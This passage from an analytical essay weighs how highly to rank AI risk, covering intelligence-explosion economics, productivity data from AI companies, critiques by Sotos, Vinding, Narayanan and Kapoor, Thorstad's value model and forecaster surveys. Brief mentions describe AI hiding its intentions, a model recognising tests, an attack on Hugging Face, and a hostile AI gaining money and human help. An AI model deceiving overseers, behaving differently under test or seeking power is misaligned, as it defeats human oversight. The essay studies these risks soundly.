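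Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make a software-driven explosion plausible. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. These models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

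Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. They took that ratio from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio never changed, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu admit that the second version could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

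They also repeated the analysis with different years, companies and prices, and described the results as qualitatively similar. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the first version's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the level under which compute stops the loop.

Much depends on how well people can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. That is a large one-off gain, but the ceiling remains unless AI systems keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs. They also cite evidence that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute but fairly small ones at low compute, so researchers relying on small tests might have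 underestimated it.

Training time may also limit how much AI research can speed up. The longest training runs take three months or more. If every generation needs such a run, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly the AI researchers think. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how far that can go.

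### What the AI companies report

Anthropic publishes the most figures on its own use of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *When AI Builds Itself*, a paper Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are large changes in how people work, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress because an AI system may write longer code than a person would, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

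Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% in the few months to August 2026. If AI did that quarter of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research and development overall would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger because people also use AI for the other three-quarters, or smaller if checking the AI's work takes a long time.

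Estimates of the overall effect vary widely. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. A year later, technical workers told METR in a survey that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, its staff estimated that they were about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives these figures and treats the last as very likely too high. People are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them, and speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. If a researcher spends half her time on code and AI makes that half four times as fast, she finishes her work only 1.6 times as fast.

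Anthropic also compared its models' judgement about what to do next in a research project with that of its human researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is some evidence against the argument that AI will remain an assistant because it lacks research taste, though choosing the next step is easier than choosing what to work on for the next year.

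OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the company didn't give the starting figure. The increase still shows that OpenAI thought AI labour was worth a growing part of its scarce compute. But its model GPT-6 Astra failed some of the company's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

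METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months from 2024. Chan and colleagues project that if the faster trend continues, AI systems will be able to do several months' worth of expert work by mid-2028. They caution that success on tests doesn't always make people more productive.

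A shorter doubling time could come from AI labour speeding up research, as Good predicted, or from companies spending more. Staff at the leading companies increased two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If higher spending caused the acceleration, progress would slow when spending slowed.

The lack of visible acceleration proves little either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. A company can pass that point before anyone notices, and progress can also be rapid without reaching it. If each cycle's effect were 2% larger than the last and a company completed four cycles a year, the effect would grow by only about 8%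 in a year, which is too little to detect in the figures above.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

To get round this problem, researchers can try to measure each link in the loop separately. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the numbers of people and computers stopped growing. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

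> (return to research) × (rise in research effort per point of AI ability) × (points of ability gained from better software)

The estimate measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It sets the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and the people and computers working on it had both roughly tripled each year. Past models suggest that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point then has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

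The measurement's result doesn't depend on the scale used for ability, which is an advantage over Thorstad's comparison of computing power with chess ratings. A different scale would change the second and third quantities in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how large the rise has been. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. If AI gave researchers little or no help at that time and made them four times as productive by 2026, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, so on these figures the loop can't yet sustain itself. If productivity only doubled, as in the upper part of METR's survey, the gain was about 4% per point.

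The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Another study listed in the paper found software efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% productivity gain. Concluding that the loop already sustains itself would therefore require both the fastest estimate of software progress and a productivity gain that the authors consider too high. Still, both figures come from the paper's own tables, and together they are enough to reverse its answer.

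The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was probably rising. AI researchers got little use out of early chatbots but considerable use out of the coding agents of 2026, so the latest points on the index may have had a larger effect than the average. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself.

Even then, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts the computing for that part a hundredfold, the total falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. The first improvements would bring rapid gains, and then the other part would limit further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured the loop during the spurt would find it above the threshold and might wrongly expect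 it to stay there.

AI's abilities might also grow quickly in AI research and slowly elsewhere. Programs that improve algorithms get fast, clear feedback, which most jobs don't offer. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 business executives, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An explosion limited to software and mathematics would still be dangerous in areas such as computer security, but it would fall well short of the machine Good described, which surpasses people at everything.

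A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separated two effects of better AI that the estimates of r combine. Greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, the limit on the speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold only when people's share of the work falls from 10% to 1%. So an explosion could depend more on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks than on how efficiently AI researchers run. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it describes what might happen if those shortages don't matter.

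Chan and colleagues reach a more urgent conclusion from much the same evidence. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern neural network research, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, but they call that evidence mixed and in some cases indirect. They rely on Ho and Whitfill for diminishing returns, Whitfill and Wu for compute, and Cunningham's paper for the current strength of the feedback loop. Whitfill is an author of all three, and Davidson is an author of Chan's paper. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among separate groups that had each collected their own data.

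They ask governments to make companies report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. That would help with the worst gap in the data, which is the spending on AI systems. Cunningham's paper found no public figures for it, and it would grow fastest if AI research began to speed itself up.

### Rapid progress without a software loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that research could speed up enormously even if r is below 1. This would need only enough AI labour, which companies can get by buying computers and making ordinary improvements to software. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because running one gets ten times cheaper and the stock of computers for running them grows 2.5-fold. This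 growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small part of the world's research. Once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

They use "a century in a decade" for the case in which ten years bring as much technological progress as the last hundred. Allowing for duplicated work and harder problems, they calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Their conservative scenario starts when AI matches the whole human research effort and assumes no software feedback loop:

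| Over the following ten years | Yearly growth | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | none |
| Software efficiency | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |

A ten-million-fold increase would bring over three hundred years' worth of progress in the decade. They accept that physical experiments would slow progress, so they raise the required increase from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

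Most of Thorstad's objections don't apply here, since the argument needs only ten years of fast growth, not acceleration, and it assumes strongly diminishing returns from the start. But the scenario is less conservative than it looks, because software efficiency rises 10,000-fold after training compute has stopped growing, and much past software progress may have depended on that growth. Without the software gains, only the thousandfold increase in computers remains. That is enough for a century of progress in a decade if research needs only thinking, but too little once the argument allows for experiments.

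The allowance is a guess. If thinking and experiments combine as in the σ = 0.5 column, no amount of AI labour can make up for a shortage of laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and design experiments far more carefully, and that robots could eventually build and staff more laboratories. They also point out that average progress can be high even if some fields stand still. However, three centuries of progress in mathematics wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

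The thousandfold increase in computers isn't guaranteed either, because companies have to pay for the machines and find somewhere to put them. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when machines will reach the human level, not whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. In another survey from that period, the median estimates were a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. From the surveys that did touch on the intelligence explosion hypothesis, Thorstad concludes that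 a "nontrivial minority" of researchers endorse it.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about an intelligence explosion with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI systems to get better at coding and mathematics and to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

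The interviewers spoke to only 25 people, whom they chose themselves, so the interviews can't show what share of the whole field agrees. A researcher can also call something a severe risk without expecting it to happen. Company and university researchers may differ because those at companies see unpublished models and results, which would make them better informed. People who expect an explosion may also be more likely to take a job at a company trying to automate research.

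These interviews also predate the coding agents of 2026, as do the August 2025 forecasts, in which experts and superforecasters thought it unlikely that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029.

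## Reasons for a low ranking that do not depend on growth, 2018–2026

Even if AI research does start to speed itself up, a donor could have good reasons to spend the next million dollars on something else. Weapons and diseases might be the real danger, whoever or whatever uses them, or the harms that AI already does might be more pressing. These arguments don't depend on an estimate of the returns to research, though some depend on an assumption about superintelligence.

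### Dangers that people already control

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, begins by observing that an intelligence cut off from the world can't hurt anyone. He distinguishes a "central system", which makes decisions, from the "peripheral systems" it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. An asteroid has no intelligence but could still end civilisation. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus, which he couldn't have done from Switzerland.

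On this view, a new superintelligence would join a list of people who can already end civilisation. If *N* people or machines can do it, and each has a small chance *P* of doing so in any year, then:

> median remaining lifetime of civilisation ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × P) years

Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. Civilisation's median lifetime is then 231 years. Adding one more biologist, or a superintelligence that is no more dangerous than a biologist, shortens it by 28 days. If there are already 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years and either addition shortens it by less than seven hours.

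A hostile superintelligence would presumably be far more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he equates with 50,000 of his biologists. Adding it to a world with 3,000 such biologists would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. But he argues that a world with 50,000 such biologists is nearer and more likely than a machine that wants to kill everyone.

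The second part of his paper defends that claim. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people each published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median lifetime would be 3.8 years. Knowledge may not be enough to create such a plague, so he also counts people with money. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least a billion dollars. If each had the same one-in-a-million chance, the median lifetime would be 251 years, but if just one of them had a 15% chance per year instead, it would fall to 4.2 years. That last example weakens his case, because it shows that one exceptionally dangerous actor, which could be a hostile superintelligence, can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

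The larger count also looks too pessimistic. If 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation every year since the end of 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 17% chance of lasting ten years. Either far fewer people are able to destroy it, or they are less likely to do so.

Sotos expects the number to rise because of "savant software", which far outperforms people in one or a few fields. Such software can give its users scarce expertise, predict the behaviour of molecules, or run automated laboratories. He reasons that software this good at biology must come before superintelligence, which has to excel in nearly every field. He also expects attackers to keep an advantage over defenders, since a disease can spread before anyone makes a vaccine.

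By 2026, the most capable AI systems were general-purpose models, so the distinction between savants and general AI had become less useful for dividing a budget. The same model might help a biologist, write software and act as an agent. Work on controlling it could then reduce both the risk that people misuse it and the risk that it acts against them.

Sotos also argues that the more likely people are to end civilisation themselves, the less risk a superintelligence can add. If people already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. This is a good reason to deal with the human threat first, but the superintelligence becomes more important once that threat is gone. Suppose human attackers have a 90% chance of ending civilisation this century and a superintelligence independently has a 50% chance. Civilisation has a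 5% chance of surviving both. Removing only the superintelligence raises that to 10%, while removing only the human threat raises it to 50%. Once the human threat is gone, removing the superintelligence adds another 50 points. If making AI safe takes decades, people can't wait until they have dealt with biological threats to start.

The list of peripheral systems may grow too. Bales and colleagues point out that people might voluntarily give AI systems power because the systems do useful work. For example, a military might let software control its drones. Sotos's advice to make dangerous technology harder to misuse would still help. Like Kruel, he expects the need for physical supplies to delay even a superintelligence, and he thinks people could use that time to stop it.

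In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful about stopping a machine once it exists because, like Kruel's critics, they think it could obtain money and human help. They also examine the view that AI is dangerous only because of human failings, such as recklessness and malice, and that addressing those failings is therefore enough. They reply that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. This also applies to Sotos's proposal, since someone has to work out which systems a hostile machine would try to use.

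### The cost of choosing too early

Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks altruists may have settled on AI as a priority too soon. His *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) replies almost paragraph by paragraph to an essay by Lukas Gloor. Gloor thought there was at least a 15% chance, even on very conservative assumptions, that machines would surpass human intelligence this century. He argued that such machines might be better than people at preserving themselves and their goals, and that some possible futures contain vast amounts of suffering. He concluded that altruists should try to influence how people build these machines, and start early.

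Vinding objects that Gloor defines "intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals but often seems to use it to mean thinking ability. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would be no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. People could improve the machines, but only as far as physics allows. Vinding says that most engines and power plants already reach 15–40% of their maximum possible efficiency. A machine at 15% can become at most 6.7 times as efficient, and one at 40% only 2.5 times. So a mind far better than ours at thinking might not be far better at everything it wanted to do.

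This is a fair warning about definitions, but a machine doesn't have to be better at everything to be dangerous. Someone who takes control of a power station gets its energy without making it more efficient. Vinding considers it highly unlikely that a single machine could become more powerful than all of human civilisation, including its technology. His comparison assumes that humans keep control of that technology, which may not hold if they have handed much of it over.

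He argues separately that people should do more research into what matters most before they commit themselves, because there may be serious risks that nobody has thought of. This research can be worth more than it costs. Suppose a donor has 100 million dollars for AI work, and spending one million on research has a 10% chance of finding a cause where money does twice as much good. The remaining 99 million would then do as much good, on average, as 108.9 million spent on AI.

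But the donor can't keep repeating that step. Each search will probably be less likely to find something better, and the danger may arrive during the search. The donor also can't fund a cause that hasn't been discovered. Vinding's argument supports spending part of the budget on comparing causes, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the rest.

He also warned against making the case for AI safety impossible to refute, and said that a long period without progress should count as evidence against it. By the same rule, the progress since 2018 should count in its favour. At the time, he listed meaningful conversation as one thing people could do and computers could not.

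### Resilience or control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will change the world, perhaps as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI safety policy should aim for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI.

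Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research may show that the true risk is zero. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always close to either zero or 100%, and more observations could show which. Nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, so further research is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

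This makes research more valuable but doesn't show that the risk deserves little money. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an impact that would cause 100 billion dollars of damage, and a defence that certainly works costs one billion. The defence is worth buying, since the expected damage is two billion. But if a telescope costing ten million can settle the question in time, it makes sense to buy the telescope first. The expected cost falls to 30 million, which is ten million for the telescope plus a 2% chance of spending one billion on the defence. With AI, the clearest evidence of a dangerous superintelligence might come from the superintelligence itself, which could be too late to prepare a defence.

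Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to appear much earlier. If somebody told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A company wouldn't trust it with anything more important until it had proved reliable. They regard a machine that hides its intentions as an engineering problem and think AI can help people detect the deception. Something like this process followed the attack on Hugging Face, though GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests.

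They also distrust cost-benefit calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe. There are no similar past events or precise models to base a probability on, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. If they are right, Kruel's 1% is no more reliable than someone else's 20%. They prefer measures that would help whichever estimate is correct, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

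The choice is harder when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Making AI models widely available lets more people build defences and prevents a few companies from holding too much power, but it would also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting wide access for now, while preparing to change course.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with its position on jobs but thought AI was dangerous enough for governments to stop companies releasing some products. It answers that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, it argues, and models that anyone can download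 are only months behind the best ones. It recommends using those months to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids against cyberattacks and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

They concede that their argument about slow economic change doesn't apply to misuse. An attacker doesn't need the years that a business may take to reorganise around a new tool. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Under 80,000 Hours' method, this neglect raises the priority of resilience work. It doesn't by itself lower the priority of preventing a takeover. Justifying that would require comparing what each kind of work achieves.

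The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she argues that the labour market isn't the main question, because AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This is why "normal" is a poor guide to risk. A technology can spread slowly through the economy and still create a rare, extreme danger, as nuclear physics did.

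In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July lecture, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one. Evidence about growth therefore still matters to this argument. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith describes how widely interpretations of that evidence differed by November. The technologist Ramez Naam had seen no sign of faster progress. METR had studied private data from Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of an acceleration there. Smith doubted that the explosion was the right thing to discuss.

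### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and invasions of privacy. Thorstad, who also doubts the predicted growth, made this argument in a 2024 blog post. In a recent version, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) warns that frightening stories may drown out sober discussion of how to regulate AI. It adds that slowing AI down could deprive people of a tool against other threats, such as new viruses and asteroids.

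Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Such talk supposedly causes distraction through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

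They find little support for most of the steps. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to 25.2 billion dollars, but this is more simply explained by the success of ChatGPT than by fear of extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians could attend to present harms while people were talking about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so readers who want more neutral evidence may prefer experiments.

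In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online survey experiments in which 10,800 participants were shown news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

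This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A donor who gives a thousand dollars to research on takeover can't give the same thousand to research on biased hiring software, however worried they are about both. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such trade-offs may exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

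Reducing the harms of existing AI could also reduce existential risk, whether or not superintelligence is possible. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if false information weakened trust between governments, they might find it harder to cooperate in a nuclear crisis or a pandemic. It is unclear how much reducing the harms would lower the risk, because the paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research.

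### What a safer century is worth

Even someone who thinks existential risk is high may overestimate the value of reducing it. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing the risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. The paper, which Harris summarises, starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction in each century is always *q*. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is:

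> v + (1 − q)·v + (1 − q)²·v + … = v/q

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *q*, so the gain is:

> (f × q) × (v/q) = f × v

The risk cancels out. A high risk gives people more danger to remove, but also leaves a shorter future to save. With *f* at 10%, the result is:

| Risk in every century | Fall in this century's risk | Value of the future if humanity gets through this century | Gain |
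|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

Removing all of this century's risk would be worth *v*, the value of one century. That is far less than Bostrom's estimates, which count the people who might live around other stars, because humanity would probably die out long before it settled them. If the risk is cut by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fraction, the cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% a century, but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%.

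A tenth of a century is still a large benefit, equivalent to ten extra years for the entire human race. A donor who could buy it for a billion dollars would probably find no better use for the money. Under the model, existential risk therefore competes with other causes again, and its ranking depends on how much of the risk a given sum removes.

As with Bostrom's argument, the size of the future cancels out when a donor compares one existential risk with another. Thorstad's result could give a donor a reason to move money from AI to malaria, but not from AI to pandemics.

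The result changes if the risk won't stay constant. The "time of perils" is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth then depends on how soon the danger ends:

| When the danger ends | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
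|---|---|
| Never | 0.1v |
| After ten centuries | 2.8v |
| After this century | 20v |

If the danger ends after this century, the same work is worth 200 times as much as it would be if the danger never ended. Later centuries may also be better than this one, which would raise the figure further.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. One is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but nobody has stated this precisely. Another is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have often done with pollution. Thorstad considers this the best of the three, but the model behind it assumes that consumption causes risk, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from new technology. The third is that people will settle other planets, which would help against an asteroid, but a misaligned AI could follow them.

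Several readers who commented on Harris's summary discussed advanced AI as a reason to believe in the time of perils, a reason Thorstad mentions only in a footnote. One said it was the main reason most people held that belief. A superintelligence that shared human values might prevent wars, stop engineered plagues and keep anyone from building a hostile rival. Another commenter considered this "severely unproven" and thought Thorstad was right to leave it for a separate paper.

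If that reason is the main one, the case for putting AI first relies on superintelligence both as the danger people have to survive and as what makes the future safe enough to be worth so much. Anyone who shares Kruel's doubts should therefore lower both the probability of the catastrophe and the value of avoiding it, unless they have another reason to expect a safe future. Those who think superintelligence is likely can raise both, but they still have to explain why superintelligence would keep the risk low for thousands of centuries. If the risk were 1% a century instead of 0.1%, the gain in the last row would fall from 20*v* to 2*v*.

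### How forecasters order the risks

Few researchers have asked the same people about AI, nuclear war and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts' figures come from specialists in each risk.

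| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts put AI first in both columns. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. In these forecasts, some people usually survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI might go on to kill the survivors. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' numbers might therefore put nuclear war first if they mainly want to protect people alive today, or AI first if they give great weight to future generations.

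The superforecasters' 0.38% is below Kruel's 1%, though the two figures are for different events. AI still ranks first among the superforecasters' extinction risks, because they considered the other causes even less likely.

These forecasts concern only the scale of the risk, not its tractability or neglectedness. They also predate ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated AI progress over the next three years, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to trust their AI forecasts less, though forecasters can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

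*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts but compared AI risks only with one another. One participant considered privacy breaches highly probable but left them off a list of the three most important risks, because laws and technical safeguards would probably deal with them soon. That participant was in effect considering neglectedness as well as scale.

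### Priorities in government and industry

By late 2026, some of the people building AI said the risk was urgent. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path" and to question whether superintelligence was inevitable.

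Their companies nevertheless kept building more capable models. The executives may have privately ranked the risk lower than they said. Each company may also have feared that a less careful rival would take the lead if it stopped alone, which is how Vinge expected competition to work. Warnings about a product's enormous power may also attract investors. Executives' statements are therefore weak evidence of their priorities, and a decision that costs them money, such as OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence.

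American politicians openly disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Common Dreams quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari as saying that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and had said the United States would not be putting on the brakes.

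Trump did sign an accord that month with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. The choice of a voluntary accord suggests that Trump gave the risk less weight than the benefits of rapid development. A government that doesn't consider AI safe might refuse to slow it down, for instance because it expects another country to catch up, but it could still require audits by law.

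Some less demanding measures had support on both sides. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people who disagreed about superintelligence could still agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They added that the federal government had not yet taken concrete action on any of these. OpenAI, however, let researchers from METR and Redwood Research spend six days investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers published a 91-page report. Platformer points out that the company did not have to make so much detail public.
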